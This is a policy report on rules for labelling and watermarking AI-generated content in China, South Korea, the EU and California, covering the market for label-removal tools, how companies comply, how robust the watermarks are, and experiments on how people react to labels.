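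The reporter generated pictures of handmade jewellery and posted them on several platforms without declaring that they were AI-generated. Every platform labelled them within ten minutes. When the reporter processed the same pictures with the tools and posted them again, no labels appeared, even on a picture that had originally carried a visible "AI-generated" mark. Within days the invented jewellery brand had followers, and someone had asked how to buy the earrings.

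This was a small test, with a few sets of pictures and no published failure rate, but it shows that ordinary buyers could get past the platforms' checks for less than the price of a coffee. The tools were simple, and Zheng Jianpeng, technical director of a compliance firm, told the newspaper that a genuine invisible watermark would have survived them. They worked because platforms mainly screen uploads for AI labels in the metadata, as analysing the pixels of every upload would be slow and expensive.

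China's decision to make metadata compulsory and watermarks optional therefore helps the simplest removal tools. If providers also had to add a robust watermark and platforms had to check for it, these tools would probably stop working. More capable methods, such as the attacks that defeated SynthID, would still work.

### Few documented cases against sellers

On 30 April 2026, the CAC launched a four-month campaign that listed tutorials on removing AI labels and the supply of removal services among its main targets. 尹 reports that by late June the authorities had acted against some tutorial authors and tool sellers, but gives no names, numbers or penalties.

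Few other cases are documented. According to the CAC's July notice, marketplaces delisted more than 1,300 "AI goods" for breaking the rules. Some of these may have been removal tools, but the notice doesn't break down the total. Local offices may also have dealt with many sellers without publicising it. Still, the public record shows far less enforcement of the ban on tools than of the rules on content.

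Unclear penalties may be part of the reason, and Xinhua reports that experts want them spelled out. Chen Qiugu, a lawyer interviewed by Southern Metropolis Daily, thinks selling a removal tool directly violates the ban. In serious cases it could also be the crime of assisting criminal activity online, but only if the seller knew that customers were using the tool for something like fraud or fabricating evidence. A seller who charges 5 yuan and never speaks to the buyer can plausibly deny knowing what the tool was used for.

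Some sellers describe their products as photo editors for removing duplicate images. Chen argues that a tool advertised as "anti-detection" or as a way to pass platform review is more than general editing software, and that such advertising shows malicious intent. The Chinese test would then work much like a purpose test, with advertising as the main evidence. It would be less useful against the teleprompter app, whose removal functions appear only after a user has installed it.

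Marketplaces look like the easiest place to start enforcement. The reporter found dozens of products by searching for a few obvious phrases, and a marketplace could run the same searches every day. Sellers could evade those searches by using vaguer wording, but that would also hide the tools from casual buyers.

It is too early to judge whether the 2026 campaign reduced supply. The newspaper ran its test less than two months after the campaign began, and prices then showed no sign of scarcity. Buying the same kinds of tool again now that the campaign has ended would be a better test.

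### Errors by platforms

Platforms also miss a lot of AI content. In February 2026 a researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk found many unlabelled AI videos on Rednote, a social platform also called Xiaohongshu. Qian also saw many on Rednote and on WeChat's video channels in early June, after the new campaign had started. Neither researcher calculated a rate.

When a file has no metadata and the user declares nothing, the platform must rely on human reviewers and on classifiers, programs that estimate whether content is AI-generated. Qian cites research in which commercial detectors recognised 91% of fully AI-generated images but only 55% of real images that AI had partly altered. A photograph of a real street with AI-generated floodwater added would fall into the second group.

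The opposite mistake is to label human work as AI. Rednote and Weibo users complain that platforms have flagged text they wrote themselves, especially when it follows a popular template. Digital artists have the same problem, and some now livestream their drawing to prove they didn't use AI.

Qian argues that these two kinds of error reinforce each other. An artist whose work keeps getting falsely labeled as AI has a reason to buy a removal tool, and each new customer supports a market that also serves people who want to deceive. This complicates the case for a ban, because some buyers are trying to correct a platform's mistake. A quick and reliable appeals process would help them more than taking down the tools.

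China's national standard specifies details such as how large a visible label must be, but sets no minimum accuracy for platforms' detection. A separate, non-binding guidance document covers detection, but Qian describes it as vague. A platform can therefore meet its duty to check uploads with a system that misses many AI-generated posts and wrongly flags many human-made ones.

### South Korea's first ten months

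By 5 February 2026, two weeks after South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect, YouTube users were sharing guides to erasing the visible marks on AI videos and pictures, and Reddit users were recommending free and paid removal services. Digital Today reports that some guides needed only the picture-editing features built into ordinary computers. A ban on dedicated removal tools would not cover those features.

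The authorities had no legal basis for punishing a user who removed a mark or a platform that carried the result. Two days before the Act took effect, lawmaker Cho In-cheol introduced a bill that would make people label the AI content they post, require platforms to maintain the labels, and ban users from removing or damaging them. The bill was in committee in February. In mid-November, technology lawyer Park Ji-yeon told a policy forum that platforms still had no clear duty to keep labels in place (홍, 2026, *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백…”별도 법률로 규율해야*). Park favours a separate law for platforms because the company that adds a label is usually not the one that has to preserve it.

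South Korea's government has concentrated on helping companies comply. The grace period suspends investigations as well as fines, and the labelling duty doesn't apply to ordinary users (문, 2026, *AI로 만든 게임 스샷도 워터마크 표시하나요?"⋯법조계 대답은*). The science ministry set up a help desk, which had received 461 online queries by late September. Of these, 212 (46%) concerned the Act's transparency duties, more than any other subject.

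Invisible marks caused particular confusion. The ministry's guidelines let companies use either a visible or an invisible mark, but those that choose an invisible one must also tell users at least once, in words or speech, that the content is AI-generated. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports complaints that this requirement makes invisible marks impractical. If companies respond by using only visible marks, their output will carry the kind of mark that the YouTube guides showed people how to erase.

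Lawmakers have proposed changes to the labelling duty. A bill that Ahn Cheol-soo introduced in July would require model developers to add machine-readable marks and the companies using their models to add visible ones. Another, from Kim Woo-young, would exempt simple editing such as colour correction. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) lists both among nine amendments introduced in about six weeks. Model developers are the companies best able to build in machine-readable marks, but neither bill, as reported, would penalise removing marks.

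The science ministry planned a public hearing on its own revisions for December 2026, after a working group had met 49 times. The media regulator is drafting a law to protect users of AI services. The law would include rights to refuse AI and to demand an explanation, according to 박 (2026), *방미통위 'AI 이용자보호법' 제정 추진…이용거부권·설명요구권 보장*.

### What nobody has counted

No figure from either country gives the share of AI content that has lost its provenance signals. A takedown total can rise because more people broke the rules, inspectors looked harder, or the campaign covered more offences. The CAC removed about 11 times as many items in the phase that ended in July as it had in February, but that doesn't mean stripping became 11 times more common.

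The totals are also small compared with the amount of content online. Qian cites an estimate of more than 130 million video uploads a day across the Chinese internet, or about 16 billion over the four months of the 2026 campaign. The two phases removed 11.6 million items of all kinds. Even if every item had been a video uploaded during the campaign, the removals would amount to about one upload in 1,400. This suggests how little we can learn from the removals about everything else online, though it doesn't measure how many violations the CAC missed, because most uploads broke no rule.

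Official totals don't include all of the platforms' own enforcement, either. Between January and April 2026, Rednote alone acted against more than 800,000 AI-run accounts, over 16 times the number of accounts in the CAC's September total for all platforms.

Figures for labels that companies added have a similar limitation. In the first four months of the rules, according to Xinhua, China's main AI services labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content, and social platforms put visible notices on 220 million. The second number is 0.15% of the first, but the gap doesn't show how many items lost their labels, because the 150 billion include text and most chatbot answers never reach a social platform.

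China is unusually well placed to measure how often labels are stripped. Its AI services must keep logs of what they generate, so the CAC could ask them for a random sample of pictures, have platforms search public posts for copies, and count how many copies still had the hidden label. Every picture in the sample would have started with a label, so any copy without one must have lost it. Audits of posts already in circulation cannot distinguish content that lost its label from content that never had one. Counting before and after a campaign against removal tools would give some indication of whether the campaign had reduced stripping.

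## How have companies complied in Europe and California?

The largest AI companies have marked much more of their output since the EU and Californian rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI now watermark text, and OpenAI's images carry Google's SynthID. But reading the marks is harder, since seven of the 13 providers Indicator examined in August did not appear to offer a public detection tool. By early December no regulator seems to have fined or sued a company under either law, and nobody had settled how much damage a mark must survive.

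### Who signed the EU Code

The Code has one section for providers of generative AI and another for deployers, the organisations that use it. On 18 November 2026 the European Commission listed 103 signatories to the provider section and 219 to the deployer section. Since 56 organisations had signed both, 266 organisations had signed in total. The provider section had 82 signatories when Indicator ran its test in August.

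The list of 103 includes organizations that are not major generators of AI content, such as Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council, and lacks several of the best-known generators.

| Main business | Signed the provider section | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| General AI models and chatbots | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Amazon, xAI |
| Images and video | Black Forest Labs, Bria.ai, Getty Images, Synthesia | Adobe, HeyGen, Luma, Midjourney, Runway, Stability AI |
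| Speech and music | Resemble.ai | ElevenLabs, Suno |
| Social video | None of the largest platforms apart from Google and Meta | TikTok and its owner, ByteDance |

A company that hasn't signed must still obey Article 50(2), and may mark its output well. In the September test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, four of the six tools with verifiable C2PA credentials (Adobe, CapCut, Grok and Runway) belonged to companies that have not signed. Meta had signed, but its tool supplied no verifiable credential.

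The missing signatures matter more for the Code's other commitments. Adobe and ByteDance make software that people use to edit pictures from other companies' generators, and neither has committed under the Code to preserve existing metadata or to refrain from offering removal tools. Stability AI's absence probably matters less, because signing would not have committed it to building marks into its open-weight models.

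### Watermarks in text

Anthropic has done the most to mark text. On 3 December, the day after the EU's deadline for older systems, its help page listed 19 Claude models with a text watermark, going back to Claude Opus 3 from 2024. The watermark applies worldwide because, as Anthropic said in August, the company has no durable way to limit it to one region. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that customers cannot turn it off.

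However, Anthropic warns that text from six of the older Claude models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer using the programming interface (API) changes the default settings. One of these settings is temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. At a temperature of zero, for example, a language model always picks the most likely word, which leaves no random choice for the watermark to use. A developer could therefore weaken the watermark without a removal tool.

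OpenAI moved later and more narrowly. In August its watermarks mainly covered images and audio, according to Axios. On 5 October it announced a text watermark, textGrain, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. textGrain applies automatically only to ChatGPT users in the EU, but API customers anywhere can turn it on for their own products.

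Someone in London can therefore get unmarked text from ChatGPT and publish it in Paris without having to remove a watermark. A company that runs its own chatbot in the EU on OpenAI's models has to switch on the watermark or mark the text some other way.

At each step, textGrain prepares several versions of the model's word probabilities, which average out to the original ones. A secret key picks one version, and the model draws a word from it at random. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) sets out the limit on how much these versions can differ, which in simplified form is:

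I ≤ β × H

Here H is the model's uncertainty about the next word, and I is how much knowing which version the key picked reduces that uncertainty. If β is close to zero, the versions are nearly identical and the signal is hard to detect. A larger β gives a stronger signal but less variety when people repeat the same prompt. OpenAI built textGrain partly to control this balance, so the company chooses how strong the signal is.

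Google also watermarks text. It has built SynthID into Gemini and released a text version as open-source software, according to InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation*. The EU's rules explain this better than California's, because California's marking duties covered images, video and audio but not text, as TechInformed pointed out in August.

### Marks on images, audio and documents

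OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would add Google's SynthID watermark to its images alongside the C2PA metadata it already used. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*, this was the first time a major rival of Google had embedded the watermark. The addition made it much harder to strip all provenance signals from OpenAI's images by accident.

Images are the only content for which OpenAI lists both a watermark and signed metadata. Its audio has a SynthID watermark but no signed metadata, and PDFs exported from its tools have C2PA metadata but no watermark, apart from any textGrain pattern in the wording. The EU Code calls for both on images, audio and documents. OpenAI says it combines them "when technically feasible", which may be why it uses only one for audio and PDFs.

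Anthropic's files have a similar gap. Claude attaches a Content Credential to the PNG and JPEG files it creates, but Anthropic doesn't describe any watermark in the pixels. A screenshot of a chart made by Claude would therefore lack the only mark Anthropic lists. These files are less likely to deceive anyone than OpenAI's, because Claude doesn't generate photorealistic pictures.

In late November OpenAI was also leaving the output of some older models in its API unmarked because it planned to retire them soon. These models included two image models and the video model Sora 2. Any company still offering an EU app built on one of them after 2 December would have had to add its own marks.

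### Who can read the marks

In August, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS ran the first broad test of providers' own detection tools. They chose 13 companies whose traffic exceeded California's original threshold of one million monthly users: Adobe, ElevenLabs, Google, HeyGen, Meta, Microsoft, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, Suno, Synthesia, TikTok and xAI, the maker of Grok. Indicator found that seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detection tool, "in seeming contravention of current legal obligations". In 243 tests, only one of the other six companies had a tool that correctly identified every image from its own generator.

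A tool counted as a failure if it missed even once, so that last result is less serious than it sounds. The missing tools are a more serious finding, because California already required companies to provide one in August, although EU systems launched before that month had until December.

The companies that signed the Code may not all have offered a tool either. Seven of the 13 companies were not on the November list of signatories, but one of them, TikTok, launched a preview detector during the summer. If Indicator counted that detector as a tool, at least one of the companies without a tool must have signed the Code.

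The tools that do exist cover different things, as the EBU's survey of detectors and the companies' own pages show.

| Provider | What its tool can check | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Images, video and audio, up to 100 MB in Gemini | Anyone |
| OpenAI | Images, audio and PDFs | Anyone |
| OpenAI, for text | textGrain watermarks | Approved research and academic institutions |
| Meta | Images, audio, and video up to 50 MB | Anyone, as a preview |
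| TikTok | Images up to 20 MB and video up to 100 MB from ByteDance's tools | Anyone, as a preview |
| Anthropic | Content Credentials on files | Anyone |
| Anthropic, for text | Claude's text watermark | Approved organisations, such as regulators, newsrooms and researchers, and some business customers |

An ordinary reader who suspects that ChatGPT or Claude wrote an article can't check its watermark. Video from OpenAI's tools is also difficult to check. The EBU found researchers and journalists uploading screenshots from a video to OpenAI's image checker, hoping to learn about the whole clip.

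AI or Not, which sells a competing detector, later retested Meta's detector and found the same weakness with cropped pictures that Reuters had found in July. It cropped 102 images made with Meta AI, and Meta's detector recognised 36 of them (35%). The detector recognised 31 of 50 pictures of people, food and objects, but only 5 of 52 landscapes and other scenes, a group that would include a picture of a flooded high street. AI or Not has an interest in making Meta look bad, but the overall rate is not far from the 45% in Reuters' test.

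Nobody appears to have repeated Indicator's full test since August. In September, Rijsbosch and colleagues mainly tested what the tools added and whether platforms acted on it.

### Enforcement so far

Neither law seems to have led to a fine, a lawsuit or a public inquiry into a company's marking by early December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), an AI law specialist's account of the 2 December deadline, mentions no cases. Regulators could have written to companies privately, as they often do before opening a formal case.

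There has been little time to build a record of compliance. Until 2 December, EU regulators could apply Article 50(2) only to systems launched since August, and many of the most widely used systems were older. In California, SB 1000 rewrote the law after about eight weeks and limited lawsuits under the old wording.

The 2024 text required each large provider to offer a free tool for checking its own content. TechInformed reports that SB 1000, as it stood in August, would let providers rely on compliant third-party tools. A company that signs its files with C2PA credentials might then be able to send users to an independent checker, which could help some of the companies that Indicator criticised comply.

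The potential penalties were small. A company that offered no tool from 2 August through 29 September would have faced a penalty of $295,000, assuming a court counted one violation a day (59 × $5,000). For a company with millions of users, publicity from a lawsuit might do more harm than the penalty.

The EU's maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover is a much stronger threat to a large company. Jarovsky explains that the limit for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000.

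### Why there is no common test of robustness

Before bringing a case over a weak watermark, a regulator would need to decide how weak is too weak. Article 50(2) refers to the state of the art "as may be reflected in relevant technical standards", but no recognised benchmark yet sets a pass mark. The Code lets companies use their own tests in the meantime, and the published results are hard to compare.

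| Watermark | Tester | What happened to the content | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID for images | Google DeepMind | A range of ordinary edits | 99.59% |
| Meta's Content Seal | Reuters | Cropping to between a third and a half of the original size | 45% |
| Meta's Content Seal | AI or Not | Cropping | 35% |
| textGrain | OpenAI | No changes, passages of 200 tokens | About 80% |
| textGrain | OpenAI | No changes, 24 languages | 42.2% to 69.0% |
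| textGrain | OpenAI | A quarter of the words changed | 17% |

The 80% and 17% figures come from Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. OpenAI's detection results vary widely even for unedited text. No language scored above 69.0% in the language test, while the 200-token test gave about 80%, though both targeted a 1% false alarm rate. The passages or settings must have differed, and a company could report whichever result looked better.

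The drop to 17% is steep for such a modest change. One likely reason is that each replaced word can also corrupt the scores of the words after it. If each score depends on five words in a row, replacing a random quarter of the words leaves all five unchanged only about 24% of the time (0.75⁵), so about three-quarters of the scores no longer carry the original signal.

Outsiders can't easily produce better figures for text because they need the detector. Anthropic gives no detection rate, before or after editing, on its help page or in its August explanation. OpenAI is working with researchers at Cornell, ETH Zurich and the Kempelen Institute in Slovakia, and plans to release textGrain as open-source software, which will let others test the method on their own models. They will still need OpenAI's detector to test the version in ChatGPT, because they don't have the key or the exact settings.

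For images, it is hard to agree on what counts as ordinary handling. Meta promised on its website that its tool could recognise its images even after cropping, but made an exception for heavy cropping in its reply to Reuters, according to Reuters' report as carried by GDN Online. The Code requires marks to survive cropping but doesn't specify how much of the picture must remain. Meta can therefore argue that keeping only a third of a picture is an extreme case, and a regulator has no set figure to cite against it. The results also depend on which pictures are tested, and Meta would have scored far better on portraits than on landscapes.

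The Code's drafters agreed on one number, a 200-token threshold for text. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said they had discussed it with major providers (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). They could set numbers for crop sizes, compression levels and false-alarm rates in the same way.

The Commission planned to launch two task forces of signatories in September to share good practice and advance the state of the art, and either could draft such a test. Companies with the weakest marks would then help decide what counts as passing, so independent researchers should also be involved in that decision. The test should include some attacks that companies don't know in advance. Otherwise, developers could design watermarks that survive the published attacks and few others.

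### More effort on adding marks than on resisting removal

Since August, companies' visible efforts have mostly gone into adding marks to more models and more kinds of content. Some of these changes also make accidental stripping less likely. OpenAI's images now have a watermark as well as metadata, and the text watermarks survive copying and pasting. There is much less sign that companies have worked to prevent deliberate removal.

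Anthropic and OpenAI have both played down the importance of heavy editing. Anthropic considers it "arguable" whether a completely rewritten text is still AI-generated, and OpenAI suggests that calling content "OpenAI-generated" may mean less after extensive changes. This is fair when a person has thoroughly rewritten an essay, but not when someone asks another chatbot to paraphrase it, because a machine still wrote every word. Cropping a picture of a flood that never happened also doesn't make it any less false.

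Companies have a stronger reason to protect quality than to resist removal, because paying customers would notice worse writing but have little reason to complain that a watermark is too easy to remove. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), a study of text watermarking after the AI Act, reports that the most prominent complaint about Claude's mark was that it would make generated code worse. Anthropic responded by promising that readers could not perceive the watermark and that it had no practical effect on quality. OpenAI has published evidence that textGrain doesn't reduce its models' benchmark scores.

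Contract terms have done little to change this. The Code requires providers to prohibit users only from removing metadata, although *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a summary of the rules by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says providers must forbid the removal of watermarks. No AI company appears to have taken public action against the developers who released tools in August to remove Claude's watermark.

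The restrictions on text detectors are the main exception. Anthropic and OpenAI give access only to approved organisations, which makes it harder for someone to keep rewriting a passage until the detector no longer recognises it. OpenAI says it is limiting access to learn about an early technology, so resistance to removal may be only a side effect. The restrictions also stop most teachers, editors and readers from checking text for the watermark.

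## What can an obligation achieve if determined users can still strip the signal?

A marking rule can keep signals on content from people who have no reason to remove them, but it does little about planned deception. In a simple model with illustrative inputs, platforms or viewers recognise 18% of AI content overall and only 2% of content made to deceive. Getting platforms to preserve the signals would raise the overall figure far more than reducing deliberate removal would. Marking could also have a side effect, since in several experiments labelling only some AI pictures made people trust unlabelled ones slightly more, though another experiment found almost no net effect.

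### Defaults and false credibility

Marking rules can be worthwhile even if determined users can still strip the signal. Most people keep a tool's default settings, so if marking is automatic and removal takes effort, most AI content should stay marked. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* argues that a realistic goal is to keep AI-enabled disinformation low enough to preserve public trust. In Rudl's *Was die neuen KI-Labels bringen und was nicht* (2026), Raphael Fischer, a researcher at the Technical University of Dortmund, calls labelling a useful building block for transparency, but adds that a label can show whether someone used AI, not whether the result is accurate.

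Default watermarks can also catch hoaxes. In the summer of 2026, a fabricated picture of US senator Mitch McConnell spread while he was out of public view after a hospital stay. The picture's SynthID watermark survived being screenshotted and shared across several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

Critics reply that the most dangerous content is the least likely to carry a signal. Paul Friedl argues in Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026) that the EU Code pays too little attention to malicious actors, who can strip the signals or choose a tool that adds none. If viewers get used to labels on AI content, they may also take an unlabelled fake to be real, in which case everyone else's compliance would help the deceiver.

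Techdirt objects instead that deepfakes have done less harm than lawmakers feared, so the rules mainly burden people who use AI honestly. Even if that is right about past harm, whether marks help viewers still depends on how much AI content viewers can recognise and what they conclude when they see no label.

### A simple model of recognition

The share of AI content that someone recognises from its provenance signal is:

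Recognised share = c(1 − r)sd

- c is the share made with tools that mark their output.
- r is the share of marked content from which someone deliberately strips the signal.
- s is the share of the remaining content whose signal survives screenshots, re-encoding and uploading.
- d is the share of surviving signals that a detector finds.

Suppose there are 1,000 AI pictures, 700 of them made by tools that add a signal (c = 0.7). Users strip the signal from 70 of those (r = 0.1), which leaves 630. After ordinary distribution, 189 still carry it (s = 0.3). The detector finds about 180 of these (d = 0.95), or 18% of the original 1,000.

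| Case | c | r | s | d | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 18% |
| Half as much deliberate stripping | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 19% |
| Every tool marks its output | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 26% |
| Twice as many signals survive distribution | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 36% |
| Deceptive content | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 2% |
| Deceptive content, half as much stripping | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 11% |
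| Deceptive content, twice the survival | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 4% |

Halving deliberate stripping barely changes the overall result because only 10% of marked content loses its signal that way. Ordinary distribution destroys 70% of the remaining signals, so helping signals survive distribution could achieve much more.

For deceptive content the order is reversed. Halving r raises recognition from 2% to 11%, while doubling survival adds only two percentage points. This is the best argument for a ban on removal tools, but such a ban would have to stop half of the people with the strongest reasons to get around it. Some might give up easily, like a seller of jewellery that doesn't exist who relies on a 5-yuan tool. Others would switch to a generator that doesn't mark its output. If the ban halved r but switching also cut c from 0.7 to 0.35, recognition would reach only 5%.

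An overall figure can hide this problem. Suppose 5% of AI content is deceptive and has an r of 0.9, while r for everything else is about 0.06. The average r is still 0.1 and the overall result is still 18%, so a regulator who tracked only the average would miss that nearly all the deceptive content was getting through.

### How the model compares with measurements

None of the four inputs has a reliable measured value for AI content as a whole.

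| Input | Closest measurement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| c | 38% of 50 image systems in 2025; nine of ten popular tools in September 2026 | The share of content, since a few tools make most of it |
| r | None | Any count of marked files that users later stripped |
| s | Close to zero for C2PA manifests on the platforms tested; high for the better watermarks | An average over the routes that real posts take |
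| d | 42% to 69% for OpenAI's text watermark by language; 35% to 45% for Meta's cropped pictures | How often anyone runs a check |

We can't calculate c from Google's count of more than 100 billion watermarked images and videos, because nobody knows how many AI images and videos exist in total. For r, we have only indirect signs of interest in removal, such as GitHub stars for removal tools and searches for them.

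Survival and detection are also hard to separate. The 99.59% reported for SynthID after ordinary edits covers both, because the test counted a mark as surviving only if the detector found it. With watermarks, detection (d) is often a bigger obstacle than survival (s). For example, most readers of an article written by Claude have no access to the detector, so d is zero for them. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*, quotes Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, as "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" by the lack of effective detection tools for the public. Even a public tool can be unreliable. The fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) found that Gemini's SynthID checks gave confused results within a single chat, a fault that Google fixed in July.

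Platform audits measure s and d together. In the September 2026 test, platforms labelled 74% of fresh uploads from tools with verifiable credentials. At that rate, with r at 0.1, the recognised share is 25% if c is 0.38 and 60% if c is 0.9. Both estimates are above 18% because a fresh upload still has its manifest, so they are too high for pictures that people download and repost.

The same researchers found that 33% of deepfakes already in circulation were labelled, compared with 61% of their own uploads. If deliberate stripping explained the whole difference, r would be about 47% for those deepfakes, but other causes probably contributed, so the true value could be much lower. The people who posted the deepfakes may also have added some of the labels themselves, and the model doesn't count those labels.

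One field measurement happens to match the model's 18%. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) checked 200 pictures made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and posted on X. OpenAI's checker found SynthID in 36 of them (18%) and C2PA metadata in none. The SynthID figure was low mainly because c was low. OpenAI was still introducing the watermark, and most of the pictures never had one. The same test should give a much higher figure for pictures made since then.

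### What people infer from a missing label

When some false items carry a warning, people find the items without one more believable, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested whether AI labels do the same. In April 2025 they showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered pictures. A control group saw no labels. For everyone else, three of the six AI pictures carried a label reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

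Labels lowered belief in the labelled pictures by about 0.09, and the two wordings worked equally well. Belief in unlabelled pictures rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much. The rise was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI pictures, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The study shows that people trusted unlabelled pictures more overall, but it does not establish that they trusted unlabelled fakes more.

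Some increase in trust in unlabeled pictures is reasonable. Half of the 12 pictures were real, but two-thirds of the nine without a label were. A viewer who knew this and had no other evidence should have raised their belief that an unlabeled picture was real by about 0.17, roughly nine times the observed change. Viewers often do have little other evidence. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), people who tried to tell real portraits from AI ones were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. The inference is unreliable for deceptive content, because a missing label is almost no evidence that a picture is real when its maker routinely avoids labels.

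*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger experiments, with 11,044 participants in total, which also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), earlier research found that the implied truth effect persists even after participants hear how the labelling policy works. A notice explaining that platforms miss some AI content may therefore not solve the problem.

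The main contrary evidence comes from *It Works When It Works*, which found that labelling had almost no overall effect on how participants judged unlabelled AI pictures. The paper's explanation is that seeing labelled pictures made participants more inclined to think unlabelled ones were authentic, but also more suspicious of pictures in general, and these two reactions cancelled out. The balance could differ on a real platform, where people see labels for months and spend only seconds on each post.

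### How people read the label itself

Labels usually make people doubt a misleading picture. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that labels reduced belief in the picture's main claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and willingness to share the picture by 0.15 and 0.11.

But people also apply the doubt to true claims. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,354 people in the EU and the United States. Each participant judged 24 posts, each pairing a true or false claim with a real or AI-generated picture. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels on all the AI pictures, and one saw labels, a third of which were wrong.

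For false claims with AI pictures, participants correctly rejected 84.9% when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But in the groups with labels, participants were less likely to believe true claims illustrated by AI pictures and more likely to believe false claims illustrated by real photographs. A standard score for telling true claims from false ones fell slightly, from 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them, where zero means no ability at all. (This drop only just reached statistical significance.)

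Participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut for deciding whether a claim was true. This would help someone who posts a genuine photograph of an old flood and claims it shows a current one. The photograph needs no AI label, and the labels on other posts may make it look more trustworthy.

Of the people who had seen labels, 75.7% still wanted them on social media. But people also doubted the labels. Even in the group where every AI picture was correctly labelled, 67.3% thought they had noticed AI pictures without a label.

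Labels have less effect on written arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. The message was about equally persuasive whether the researchers attributed it to an expert AI model, attributed it to a human expert or left it unlabelled. This makes sense, because an argument can be good regardless of who wrote it, whereas a photograph persuades partly by being evidence that something happened. For factual text, the results are mixed. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that British adults thought a news article was less accurate when it was labelled. But The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which AI labels made scientific misinformation more credible and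 correct information less credible.

### When partial labelling does more harm than good

The model and the German experiment together give a rough break-even point. If platforms label a share f of AI pictures, the average change in belief across all AI pictures is:

Change = −0.091f + 0.019(1 − f)

This is zero when f is about 17%, so at the model's starting value of 18%, the lower belief in labelled pictures almost exactly offsets the higher belief in the rest. If preserving signals raised f to 36%, average belief in AI pictures would fall by 0.02. Average belief in deceptive pictures, for which f is 2%, would rise by about 0.017.

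These changes are small, and the calculation probably overstates the harm. It uses the increase for all unlabelled pictures, while using the lower estimate for AI pictures alone would move the break-even point to 11%. Half of the AI pictures in the experiment had a label, so a feed with fewer labels might produce a smaller side effect. The critics still have a point, because a rule that labels harmless AI pictures but misses almost all the deceptive ones could make the deceptive ones slightly more believable. The best response is to label a larger share of AI pictures, or to make viewers less likely to treat a missing label as evidence that a picture is real.

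### Measures that change or bypass the inputs

| Measure | Effect in the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on platforms to preserve and read signals | Raises s and d | Can't help if the content arrives without a signal |
| Signing authentic camera footage | Bypasses the model by marking real pictures | Most real pictures have no signature |
| Forensic detection | Bypasses c, r and s | False alarms, and weak results on new generators |
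| Penalties for deceptive use | Reduce the amount of deceptive content | Someone has to find the culprit |

**Platform duties** offer the largest gain for ordinary AI content, and some platforms have shown it is achievable. IPTC notes that in Indicator's March 2026 audit, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every picture and video from OpenAI's models. The same three platforms did worse with other generators, so the duty needs to cover all common formats. If every signal survived distribution, the overall result in the model would rise from 18% to 60%, but the result for deceptive content would reach only 7%.

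Marking rules such as Article 50(2) mainly affect c, while platforms control much of s, and d depends on whoever holds the detector. Friedl therefore proposes a regulator-led forum in which developers, platforms and researchers would have to keep cooperating and regularly reconsider who gets access to detection tools. The Code's voluntary task force is a weaker version of this.

**Signing authentic footage** reverses the incentive to strip, because a news photographer who wants viewers to believe her picture has a reason to keep its signature. By late 2025 most major camera makers supported C2PA, according to *Dream machine* (2026). But the signature still has to survive distribution. If 10% of real photographs were signed, and s and d kept their starting values, viewers could verify about 3% of all real photographs. So for years, a missing signature would be very little evidence that a picture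 is fake. A signed picture can also mislead, because a signing camera can photograph a screen that shows an AI picture.

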